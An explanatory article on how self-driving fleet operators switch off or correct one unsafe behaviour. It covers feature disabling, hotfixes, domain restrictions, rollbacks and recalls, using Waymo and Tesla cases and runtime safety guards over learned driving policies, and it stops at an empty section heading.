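# Disabling one unsafe behaviour in a fleet of self-driving cars without handing control back to millions of drivers

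## The problem and how a fleet's software is changed

In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, reported to the US government that its cars might, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Thousands of the cars were in service without drivers. Three had entered the same active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already barred the whole fleet from the state's freeways. Waymo had no corrected software ready. It took its cars off freeways in other states too, and continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

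The cars in a self-driving fleet use the same automated driving system, the hardware and software that decide what a car does and steer, brake and accelerate it, so an unsafe behaviour found in one car is usually present in the rest. Switching the whole system off would stop the behaviour, but it would also remove everything the system does well. People who had been letting their cars drive would have to take the wheel, and cars with no driver would stop wherever they could. There are several narrower measures, and companies have tried most of them on public roads since 2021.

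### Supervised cars and driverless cars

What happens when the system withdraws depends on the kind of car. The usual terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels depend on who drives and who provides the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of what it can handle. In a Level 2, or supervised, car, the system steers and controls speed while a person in the driver's seat must watch the road and be ready to act. In a Level 3 car, the system drives, but a person must resume driving when prompted. In a Level 4, or driverless, car, the system does all the driving within set limits and provides its own fallback, so nobody inside is responsible for taking over.

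SAE International attaches the level to the feature in use, so a single car may have features at several levels. It also assigns roles by design, whatever people actually do, and a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* reduces this to a rule of thumb: if you have to pay attention, you are driving, however much the car helps. (Strictly, the standard keeps the name "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. Supervised cars can have the same bad habits, though, and the looser everyday sense covers both.)

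In a supervised car, the person in the driver's seat takes over. That person was officially the driver all along, but must now switch from watching to steering, perhaps within seconds, which carries its own risks. A driverless car has no such person, so its system must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop, used when the car cannot continue its trip safely. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation* describes this as the job of a Level 4 system after a malfunction. A stop on the shoulder qualifies, and so can a stop in a traffic lane, though that can endanger people in the vehicles behind.

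Remote staff can help a stranded car in two ways. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that the standard distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, a person elsewhere takes over all the driving. In remote assistance, a person tells the car where to go when the system cannot work that out, but the system still drives, so this kind of help relies on the same software that a company may want to switch off.

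Each system also has an operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it may drive. *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The domain starts as the company's statement of what the system can do, but the company can also shrink it quickly.

### Where a behaviour resides

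In the traditional design, an automated driving system divides its work into stages. Perception uses cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to detect lanes and signs and to estimate the position and speed of each vehicle and person. Prediction estimates where those vehicles and people will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed for the car, balancing progress against comfort, traffic law and the risk of collision. Control software then turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

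Suppose a car drives past a row of cones into a closed lane. Perception may have missed the cones, or it may have detected them all while the planner gave more weight to a stored map that showed the lane as open. Prediction could also be at fault if it treated a construction truck pulling into the lane as ordinary traffic that the car could follow. These failures look identical from the roadside but need very different repairs. Engineers would address missed cones with new training examples, but would address overreliance on the map by changing how the planner weighs its evidence. Repairing the wrong stage may stop the behaviour in the one scene used for testing but not in other scenes.

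The fix also depends on whether people wrote the faulty part or a machine learned it. Engineers can find and delete a hand-written rule, but a neural network's behaviour arises from millions of numerical weights set together in training, so there is no single line of code to remove. Some systems now learn nearly the whole job of driving. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. In such a design, one network turns camera images into driving decisions, and it may have no identifiable boundaries between seeing, predicting and planning.

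### Why one fault becomes many

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly. When cars run the same software, a scene that causes one to fail is likely to cause others to fail too. The three taxis in one construction zone on Route 101 fit this pattern. Failures can also coincide across a city. Nearly 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped unexpectedly in Wuhan in late March 2026 (Báo Mới, *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện*, 2026).

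A fault that is rare in one car occurs regularly across a large fleet. Baidu (2026) reported about 34 million autonomous kilometres for Apollo Go in the third quarter of the year, or roughly 370,000 a day. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in a million kilometres would appear about every three days, whereas a private motorist who drives 20,000 kilometres a year would meet it once in fifty years.

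Because the cars share software, one good correction can repair all of them, though fleets are seldom uniform. In November 2026, Waymo's cars in Texas consisted of 874 Jaguar I-PACEs and 447 newer Ojai vehicles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Where sensors or computers differ, engineers may have to adapt and test a correction more than once.

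### Five responses

A company that has found a dangerous habit can do five things about it, and it often does more than one at a time.

The company responsible for the fleet can switch off one function and leave the rest running, so that a car no longer changes lanes by itself but still keeps its lane. This works where engineers can separate the unsafe behaviour from the rest of the system. The company can also change the software, by rewriting a rule or retraining a network, so that the car handles the same situation properly. A hotfix is an urgent change of this kind, released outside the normal schedule. A third option is an operating restriction, which reduces the operating domain to keep cars away from situations they handle badly but leaves the unsafe behaviour in the software.

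A rollback returns the cars to an earlier version of the software. This helps only if the earlier version did not have the unsafe behaviour, and it brings back any faults the newer version had fixed. Finally, a company can stop the fleet. This requires no understanding of the cause, which makes it especially useful in the first hour of an emergency, but it is the most disruptive of the five options for everyone relying on the cars.

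In November 2026, Waymo combined two of these. The restriction immediately kept its cars off freeways and gave the company time for the slower work of changing the software.

### Updates, staged rollouts and recalls

Most of these measures reach the car through an over-the-air update, which is new software that the maker sends wirelessly. Typically, the car downloads the new version into spare storage while the old one keeps running, checks a digital signature to confirm where the file came from, and installs it when parked. If the car keeps the old version in storage, a rollback can be little more than a restart from that copy; otherwise, the maker has to send the old software again.

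Any software change may cause a regression, which is a fault in something that worked before. Engineers look for regressions by replaying recorded drives and by running the new version in simulation. The Straits Times reported that Baidu's simulator Apollo World, which the company launched in November 2026 and uses for training, can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, about as much as a test car with a safety driver covers in three years. Simulation can only test the situations it reproduces faithfully. For other situations, companies use a staged rollout, in which they send the update to a few cars first and then to the rest in steps.

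A staged rollout limits how many cars a regression can reach, but it is much weaker at finding rare regressions. If 1% of the fleet that drives 370,000 kilometres a day received the new version, a regression that occurs once in a million kilometres would take about nine months, on average, to appear, and a two-week trial would have roughly a one in twenty chance of catching it. Meanwhile, the other 99% of the cars would still have the unsafe behaviour that the update was meant to remove. A company with an urgent hotfix therefore has to choose between testing longer for new faults and removing the old one sooner, without knowing how large either risk is.

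A recall is the legal process by which a maker reports a safety defect and remedies it. In the United States, the maker files the recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, which also has powers to press for one. When the defect is in software, the remedy may be an over-the-air update, which doesn't require the owner to take the car to a dealer.

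Two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 show that a recall can come before or after the cars are repaired. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes both. One concerned cars that responded badly to police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished updating the fleet on 6 November, thirteen days before it filed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy. Neither recall took any cars off ordinary streets, so all the recalled cars could keep carrying passengers.

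### Who owns the cars

DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The interim target is 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

The size of Apollo Go's fleet is less certain. Baidu said in October 2026 that the service reached 30 cities, but 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) pointed out that the company did not disclose how many cars it had. Its last figure, reported in Shanghai Metals Market's *Baidu's Apollo Go surpasses 11 million rides*, was more than 1,000 driverless cars in May 2025. Service in Wuhan was still returning in stages in November 2026.

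Tesla has two fleets. The much larger one consists of customers' cars with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which despite its name is a Level 2 system. A federal investigation into the system covered 2.9 million vehicles, essentially every Tesla with the technology (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, 2026). The 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026 are a better guide to how many people use it (Tesla Mag, *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct*, 2026). The smaller fleet is driverless. Tesla had registered 1,556 robotaxis in Texas by 25 November 2026, including 822 Cybercabs, which are two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals (Tesla Mag, *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*, 2026). This is an imperfect measure of the cars in service, because a registered car may not be carrying riders and the count leaves out Florida, where Tesla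 began driverless rides in July (The Standard, *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows*, 2026).

How quickly a company can respond probably depends more on who owns the cars than on how many there are. A company that owns its taxis can install an update at the depot and keep each car there until the installation succeeds. It can also pull the whole fleet off freeways by changing the routes it assigns. A maker whose cars belong to customers has to wait until each car is parked and connected, and in many cases until the owner agrees to install the update. The maker is also taking away something that customers have paid for. Tesla's system costs $99 a month in the United States, according to Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026). If a maker disables the whole system, every driver who was using it has to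 take over.

The two arrangements are becoming less distinct. The Chinese carmaker XPeng plans to supply vehicles, software and dispatching while local partners run the service. Báo Mới observed that the contract must then make clear who monitors the fleet. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, Tesla has begun offering Cybercabs to private buyers, with the first deliveries planned for December 2026, and promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027. A Cybercab's owner could be sitting in the car when the system stops driving and have no way to steer it.

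### Three tests

Three questions show how well a response worked, whichever of the five a company chose.

Sending an update to every car does not show that the unsafe behaviour has stopped. The Straits Times reported that NHTSA began asking in November 2026 whether an update Waymo had released in late 2025 had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place. A fair test compares how often the behaviour occurred per kilometre driven before and after the change, because raw counts are misleading when a company plans to double its fleet within months.

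Disabling an unsafe behaviour may also stop passengers from taking some trips, turn off other functions along with the faulty one, or introduce a regression that nobody notices until later.

Another question is who had to take over. It may be the person in the driver's seat, remote staff, a police officer dealing with a taxi stopped in the middle of a junction, or nobody. Stopping the fleet does well on the first question and badly on the other two. An operating restriction may require no takeover if the company applies it before the cars set out, but the unsafe behaviour remains in the software, and the cars will repeat it if they return to the closed roads before engineers have corrected it.

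## Tesla's rolling stops and its withdrawn release of October 2021

In January 2022 Tesla agreed to stop 53,822 cars in the United States from rolling slowly past stop signs, without changing the rest of their driving. Tesla had designed the cars to roll past the signs at some junctions, as many human drivers do. The cars had Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta), the test version of the supervised system that Tesla now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

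### Seven conditions

The function worked only at all-way stops, which are junctions where every approaching road has a stop sign. A car could pass through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping first. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the company listed seven conditions that all had to hold:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
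3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The system detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. The system detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. Visibility was good enough on the approach.
7. Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla introduced the rolling-stop function on 20 October 2020, in a release for a small group of early-access customers. A year later, version 10.3 of FSD Beta let drivers choose between three profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive. The electric-car news site InsideEVs reported that the descriptions of both Average and Assertive included warnings about rolling stops, though Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, mentioned only Assertive. Tesla did not explain how the function had worked before the profiles existed.

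Claims Journal reported that FSD Beta had grown from a few thousand US cars at the end of September 2021 to nearly 60,000 by late January 2022. Tesla had first released rolling stops to a small test group, and the feature was now in more than 50,000 cars without any further decision about whether it was safe.

NHTSA discussed the function with Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022. Tesla decided on a recall on 20 January, ten days after the first meeting, and filed its report on 27 January. The function had been on public roads for fifteen months. Tesla expected to start sending out software release 2021.44.30.15, which removed the function, in early February.

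### Why the rest of the system could keep driving

Tesla did not publish the code, but judging by the seven conditions for a rolling stop, it probably had to change little. The software already made a full stop whenever a condition failed, so fixing the driver's setting permanently at "off" would have been enough. Engineers did not have to design or train a replacement. They also had some evidence of how cars drove without the function, because cars in the Chill profile always stopped, according to InsideEVs.

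The function was separable because the software could recognise its trigger and there was an acceptable default when the trigger was off. Many driving behaviours have neither a recognisable trigger nor an acceptable default.

Disabling rolling stops delayed drivers by a few seconds at quiet junctions. Nobody had to take over, because the system still steered, braked and chose its route as before. Owners did have to install the update. Tesla's *Important Safety Recall* letter told them how to find their software version and asked anyone with an older one to accept the pending release. *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign*, a third-party copy of federal recall data, gives a completion rate of 100%, so all or nearly all owners eventually did.

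That figure counts installations and doesn't show whether the cars then stopped completely. After the recall, InsideEVs reported that a Model 3 driver said police had ticketed him because his car kept rolling at a stop sign. He did not say which profile he was using, and one driver's account is weak evidence. But a car can fail to stop even without a rolling-stop setting, for example by miscalculating where the line is or releasing the brake too early. A year later, NHTSA was still objecting to incomplete stops in a much larger recall, so other causes apparently remained after Tesla removed the deliberate one.

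### Whether rolling stops were dangerous

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, denied there had been any safety issue. In a post that Claims Journal quoted, he said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. In its report, Tesla gave a higher maximum speed of 5.6 mph, but said it knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, gave a fuller defence in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022) and in the discussion below that post. He argued that rolling through a deserted junction is safe, and that a car moving at the permitted speed can stop in 1.1 feet. He noted that many countries use few stop signs, relying on yield signs and roundabouts, and have better safety records than the United States. He also pointed out that an ordinary car will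 drive past a stop sign unless somebody brakes, and that regulators do not call this a defect.

The stopping distance is about right, but it assumes nearly the hardest possible braking on a dry road and is measured from when the brakes take hold. At 5.6 mph, a driver who needs one second to notice that the system has missed a cyclist will travel about eight feet before braking. The comparison with roundabouts is also imperfect. Drivers there expect one another to keep moving, whereas a pedestrian at an all-way stop may step out because the approaching car is supposed to stop.

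Philip Koopman, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to the word "relevant". He asked, in remarks reported by Futurism, what would happen if the system classified a child crossing the street as not relevant. He said the rolling stop was an unsafe behaviour that "should never have been put in vehicles."

This seems to me the stronger argument, and it applies to several of Tesla's seven conditions. Those about moving cars, pedestrians and visibility all depend on the car's perception, so they aren't independent safeguards. If low sun or a parked van hides a child, the system may wrongly classify the junction as empty and visibility as adequate. A mandatory full stop doesn't depend on either assessment, and it gives both the system and the driver more time to look.

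According to a reader who quoted Koopman under Templeton's post, the professor also objected that people who chose the profile would be liable if the car hit somebody, even though they did not know the exact conditions for a rolling stop until the recall disclosed them. Templeton agreed that many users had not known their cars could roll through stop signs. But Templeton replied that they had knowingly accepted a system that made far more dangerous mistakes, and that the rolling stop was merely the only deliberate one.

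If Templeton is right about that, Tesla removed the behaviour that was easiest to remove and left more dangerous ones in place. That is a weak reason to have kept it, because the function saved a few seconds per junction and even a small risk of hitting someone would outweigh that benefit. NHTSA pointed out that federal law on unsafe defects also covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe."

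### A weekend in October 2021

The release that introduced the three profiles had caused a different problem three months earlier. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent FSD Beta 10.3, numbered 2021.36.5.2, to its early-access customers. Some of them were new to the programme because Tesla had just admitted owners who scored 99 or higher on its measure of careful driving, according to Cristovao in *Tesla releases FSD Beta 10.3.1 to address issues in 10.3*.

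On Sunday morning, customers began to report false collision warnings and sudden braking. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla rolls back FSD Beta V10.3 after early issues discovered by testers*, published the same day, added that some cars would not engage FSD Beta or even basic Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for steering and cruise control. Vice found that the false warnings also occurred with Full Self-Driving switched off, so driving by hand did not entirely avoid the problem.

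Tesla later explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). The car's driving computer had two chips, one of which could sleep to save power while the car was parked in a standby or security mode. With the new release, the chips sometimes failed to communicate properly when the sleeping chip woke. The neural networks that processed video on that chip then ran less consistently and could assign a negative velocity to another vehicle. The system could therefore mistake a car ahead for one approaching fast, and sound the alarm or brake.

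Tesla acted within hours. It cancelled the release on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars it switched off forward-collision warning, which alerts a driver to an impending crash, and automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver does not react. It also returned some cars to earlier software.

Musk announced that Tesla was going back to version 10.2, according to MobileSyrup (2021). Cristovao found that owners instead received 2021.36.5.1, an ordinary public release without FSD Beta, and could not work out why. Tesla's report refers to "the nearest available version", which may explain the choice, since 2021.36.5.1 was the release numbered just before the faulty one and 10.2 belonged to an older series. Drive Tesla Canada reported that Tesla considered the matter urgent enough to send the older software over the mobile network to cars that were not on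 Wi-Fi.

By 12:20 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday, several owners said that the rollback to the older release had been waiting to install on their cars and had then disappeared. Those cars probably stayed on the faulty version, with their collision functions off, until a correction arrived.

By Sunday evening engineers could reproduce the fault at will, had traced it to the chips and had written a new release, 2021.36.5.3, which they tested overnight. Tesla began sending it out on Monday morning, first to selected cars while it watched for complaints, Cristovao reported. It switched the collision functions back on as each car installed the release. On Tuesday Tesla decided to treat the episode as a recall. According to InsideEVs, NHTSA had recently told the company that an over-the-air update that fixes a safety defect requires a recall notice.

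When Tesla filed its report on Friday 29 October, it counted 11,704 affected cars, and all but 17 already had the corrected software. In an amended report in December, Tesla raised the total to 11,728 and said the last cars had installed the correction by 12 November. The company had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

### What the rollback cost

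Customers whose cars went back to the public release lost FSD Beta for about a day. They still had regular Autopilot, so the main change was that they had to drive themselves on city streets. Tesla apparently sent no email explaining the rollback. Cristovao described owners wondering whether to install a release without the feature they had been testing, or whether Tesla had sent it by mistake.

The loss of emergency braking was more serious, because it protects people even when a human is driving. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s handling of braking bug in public self-driving test raises alarms* cited numerous posts from owners who said that Tesla had not told them it was off. They had found out by scrolling through the menus on their dashboard screens. Until then, they had no reason to compensate by leaving a longer gap to the car in front.

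Tesla could switch off emergency braking as easily as it later switched off rolling stops. Switching off rolling stops removed only the unwanted behaviour, but switching off emergency braking removed the genuine braking along with the false braking, because the fault was in the perception that both relied on. Whether this made the cars safer that day depends on how often they would have braked falsely in front of close traffic and how often they would have prevented a real crash, and Tesla published neither number. Switching the function off was a reasonable emergency measure given what the company knew on Sunday morning, but it had little excuse for not telling the drivers.

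A smaller first release might also have caught the fault, depending on its size. Tesla received about one customer report for every 300 cars. If it had sent the release to 1% of the group, or 117 cars, it would have had roughly a one in three chance of receiving at least one report over a similar period. With 10% of the group, the chance would have been about 98%, and some 10,500 cars would have avoided the fault. These estimates assume that each report came from a different car and that the first cars were typical of the rest. Tesla did use a staged rollout for the correction on Monday.

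Musk defended the release by saying that Tesla had a public beta because internal testing could not cover every combination of hardware and conditions. He was right about that limit, and restricting the release to an early-access group kept the fault from most of Tesla's customers. But the Los Angeles Times questioned whether anyone could safely test such software on this scale on public roads, and noted that other companies used trained drivers where Tesla used its customers. People driving behind these cars were also exposed to the test without having agreed to it.

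### Four behaviours without a switch

The fault of October 2021 had a single cause, and Tesla could delete the rolling stop as a unit. The recall of February 2023 was harder in both respects. It concerned four kinds of behaviour at junctions and in changing speed zones, and Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists the cause of the defect only as "NR", for "not reported". The recall covered all 362,758 cars in the United States that had FSD Beta or were waiting to install it.

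NHTSA had raised the four behaviours on 25 January 2023 and asked Tesla to file a recall. The agency had tested the cars itself and, according to Green Car Reports, found "an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety". Tesla agreed to a recall on 7 February but did not accept the agency's analysis. It had identified 18 warranty claims that might be related, and knew of no injuries or deaths.

NHTSA and Tesla described the behaviour differently. NHTSA's *Full Self-Driving Software May Cause Crash* (2023) describes the fault as cars entering junctions with stop signs "without coming to a complete stop". Tesla wrote of the "perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", which suggests that the car did stop, but too briefly for some observers. A company would look for a different repair depending on which description it accepted.

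The changes appear in Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*:

| Situation | NHTSA's objection | Tesla's change |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow lights | Cars entered junctions without due caution | New decision logic that weighs the braking needed to stop, the time needed to enter and leave the junction, and the distance the car would cover before the light turned red |
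| Stop signs | Cars entered without a complete stop | A more noticeable and natural slowdown on the approach |
| Speed limits | Cars responded too little to new limits, or to a driver's choice of a speed above the limit | An earlier response to signs, a warning glow when the set speed is more than 50% over the limit, and no option to exceed the limit by a fixed amount |
| Turn-only lanes | Cars went straight on | The car treats the manoeuvre as a lane change and signals |

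Tesla could not simply switch off its cars' yellow-light behaviour, because a car approaching a yellow light must either stop or continue. Always stopping would sometimes mean braking hard in front of the vehicle behind, and always continuing would mean running red lights. Tesla could fall back on a full stop at all-way stops, but at yellow lights it had to improve how the car chose between stopping and continuing.

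One part of the recall concerned a setting that let drivers choose a fixed margin above the speed limit. Tesla removed this setting, much as it had removed the rolling stop. It kept the option to exceed the limit by a percentage, so drivers could still set their cars to speed.

Two of the other changes do not fully remove the behaviour NHTSA had complained about. Tesla described how the new approach to stop signs would feel, but did not promise that every car would come to a complete stop. It also did not forbid cars to go straight on from a turn-only lane. It could perhaps have made them turn and find another route, though this would have made trips longer. Instead, they would now signal before going straight on, which helps nearby drivers but leaves the car in the wrong lane.

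The work also took longer. Tesla began sending out the corrected version, FSD Beta 11.3.1, on 6 March, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*. That was nearly six weeks after NHTSA had raised the problem, and cars with an NVIDIA Tegra processor had to wait longer. Hetzner (2023) reported in *Tesla halts rollout of self-driving tech ahead of Investor Day* that Tesla had stopped giving FSD Beta to new users in the meantime. The system then cost $15,000. Customers who already had it could apparently keep using it, according to InsideEVs.

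The pause stopped the number of exposed cars from growing, but it didn't change the behaviour of the cars that already had the system. Until their update arrived, safety depended on drivers noticing the mistake and intervening. Disabling FSD Beta in every car for those weeks would have left several hundred thousand people to do all their own city driving. Rolling back to an earlier version of FSD Beta would not have helped, because Tesla's report lists every earlier version as affected.

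Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon, doubted that an update could fix everything on the list. He argued that a system that relies on cameras will miss things, and that Tesla would have fixed these problems long before if it could (Krisher, 2023, *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*). His argument is stronger for speed signs, which a camera has to read, than for yellow lights, where the car may detect the signal correctly and still respond badly.

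A smaller share of cars received the remedy than in the rolling-stop recall. *Full self-driving software may cause crash*, another copy of federal recall data, gives a completion rate of 96.5%, which would leave about 12,700 cars without a recorded remedy. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation that again included Teslas going straight on from turn-only lanes. By then, Tesla had moved to a learned driving system with no separate lane-choice rule for engineers to switch off.

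## Removing a behaviour from a neural network that drives

When Tesla removed the rolling stop in 2022, engineers could lock one setting to "off". Version 12 of Full Self-Driving had no such setting. Elon Musk live-streamed a drive around Palo Alto with an early copy in August 2023, and said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and the new version had almost none of it. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that the software had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign. At one junction, the car slowed, rolled over the painted line and carried on.

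### How a network learns to roll

Version 12 learned from video of people driving, a method known as imitation learning. Each training example pairs a short run of camera images with the path the human driver then took. The network outputs a path, and the training program measures how far it is from the driver's. The program then slightly adjusts millions of the network's numerical weights to reduce the difference, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. The trained network is a policy, the engineers' term for whatever turns a car's observations into its actions.

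This procedure does not separate good habits from bad ones. Suppose nine drivers in ten cross the stop line at 2 metres per second and the tenth stops. If training penalises the squared error in speed, the network scores best by predicting the average, 1.8 metres per second, which is a rolling stop. A network that chooses among several possible paths can avoid averaging, but it would still learn that rolling is the most likely choice.

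Real drivers may be worse than that. During the stream, Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software, said 0.5% of people actually stop. Notebookcheck reported the figure as the share of people who come to a complete halt at every stop sign, in which case drivers could make complete stops much more often than 0.5% of the time. Either way, ordinary footage must contain many rolling stops. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the network to obey the signs because regulators insisted, but judging by the drive, this had not fully worked.

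The weights that make a car roll through stop signs probably also help it creep forward at a blind corner or edge through a car park. Engineers who change those weights to remove the rolling stop may also alter the other behaviours, and they can't tell which ones by reading the weights.

Companies differ in how much of the car's reasoning they leave inside the network. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for its European approval, describes a network that imitates good human driving and argues that this approach does not fit regulations written as fixed rules. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, also describes a policy with no hand-coded driving rules, which the company has used on real roads. Waymo relies heavily on learned models too, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's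 model also produces an explicit list of objects and a map of the lanes. To add a rule about stop lines, engineers need the system to output the line's location.

### A rule over the planned path

The least invasive remedy leaves the network unchanged. A separate program checks each path before the car follows it, and rejects or changes any path that breaks a rule. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a layer that uses both rules and machine learning to check every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law.

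Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built a simpler version. They froze the weights of a trained driving network, TransFuser v6, and added a "guard" with five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule limits either the throttle and brake or the steering. If the network's command satisfies every limit, the car carries it out unchanged. Otherwise the guard substitutes the nearest command that does.

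They tested the guard in simulation on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contained the same hazard, but one used familiar objects and the other changed their appearance and arrangement. With the guard, the car completed 81.3% of the unfamiliar routes cleanly, up from 70.7%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of these routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 15.0% to 7.7%.

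The guard made familiar driving slightly worse. An overall driving score fell from 90.2 to 86.7 on the familiar routes and from 94.5 to 89 on a second benchmark. Infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. In one scene the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only stop the car, because it cannot provide a different path. The scores without the guard came from a public leaderboard, so differences between the two sets of runs may account for some of the change.

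Such a rule can only act on situations that the car detects. When the rule is wrong, it usually delays the car or surprises drivers behind it. A company whose cars already have such a layer can write a new rule in hours and perhaps release it within days, spending most of that time on tests. Adding the layer to a system that has none is a much larger project.

### A stop-sign rule in numbers

A learned planner might roll through stop signs at 2.5 metres per second, the top speed Tesla's old function allowed. Engineers might then decide to place a stop-sign rule over it.

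The rule must trigger only when the car has detected a stop sign that applies to its lane, the stop line is still ahead, and the car has not yet stopped for this sign. Without the last condition, the car would stop and never leave.

While the trigger holds, the rule limits the car's speed to

v = √(2ad)

where *d* is the distance to the line and *a* is the braking rate. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues use this formula for red lights. With gentle braking of 2 m/s², the limit is 50 km/h at 48 metres from the line, 23 km/h at 10 metres and zero at the line itself. A planner that has already slowed to 2.5 metres per second stays under the limit until the last 1.6 metres, where the rule brings the car to a halt. After a second, say, the rule marks the sign as obeyed and lets the planner decide when the junction is clear. The rolling stop has gone, and the rest of the car's driving has barely changed.

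If a parked lorry hides the sign until the car is 15 metres from the line and still travelling at 50 km/h, the car can stop in time only by braking at 6.4 m/s², close to an emergency stop. A driver following at the same speed who takes 1.5 seconds to react will travel 21 metres before braking.

| Distance at which the car detects the sign | Braking by the car | Braking needed by a driver 20 m behind | Braking needed by a driver 10 m behind |
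|---|---|---|---|
| 48 m | 2.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² |
| 15 m | 6.4 m/s² | 6.8 m/s² | 23 m/s² |

An ordinary car on a dry road can brake at about 8 m/s², so the driver 10 metres behind will hit the self-driving car. Engineers could limit the braking to 4 m/s² when somebody is following closely, but then the car would stop nine metres beyond the line, probably in the middle of the junction. If the crossing is empty, continuing might be safer, but that is the behaviour the rule was supposed to remove. The five rules in Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard don't account for vehicles behind, so a company would have to add this trade-off itself.

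If the car never detects the sign, the rule has no effect and the network drives as it learned to. That is especially likely when the rule and the planner depend on the same cameras and perception software. A stored map can also show where the sign is, as long as nobody has moved it since the last survey. It is also dangerous for a car to mistake a side road's sign for its own, because it may stop on a main road, where drivers behind have no reason to expect it.

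### Switching to a simpler controller

A runtime monitor can transfer the driving to different software rather than just correct one command. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the classic arrangement, in which a capable controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the machine and a monitor switches to a simpler, safer backup when needed. Engineers originally proposed the design so they could test and update complex controllers on safety-critical machines.

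NVIDIA sells a system like this to carmakers. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes the version in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which runs an end-to-end learned system alongside a conventional safety system. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief shows the car following either a checked plan from the learned system or a fallback plan from the conventional one.

The monitor has to detect trouble early enough for the simpler controller to deal with it, and what it should look for depends on the behaviour. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a learned driver's proposed path against the current navigation instruction and a speed condition. This would catch a car that starts to turn left when its route goes right, but it would probably miss a rolling stop, because the car follows the correct route at low speed.

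The fallback in that experiment was a rule-based planner that had a detailed map and the true position of every vehicle in the simulator. A real fallback has to work from the car's own sensors and may drive more clumsily than the network it replaces. If the monitor switches to the fallback too readily, the ride becomes hesitant, and other drivers may see the car abandon a merge halfway through.

Switching to a fallback system is attractive for a fleet because nobody inside the car has to take over. A company whose cars already have a tested fallback could change the switching threshold almost as quickly as it could add a rule. Other companies would first have to develop and validate a second driving system.

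### Retraining on corrected examples

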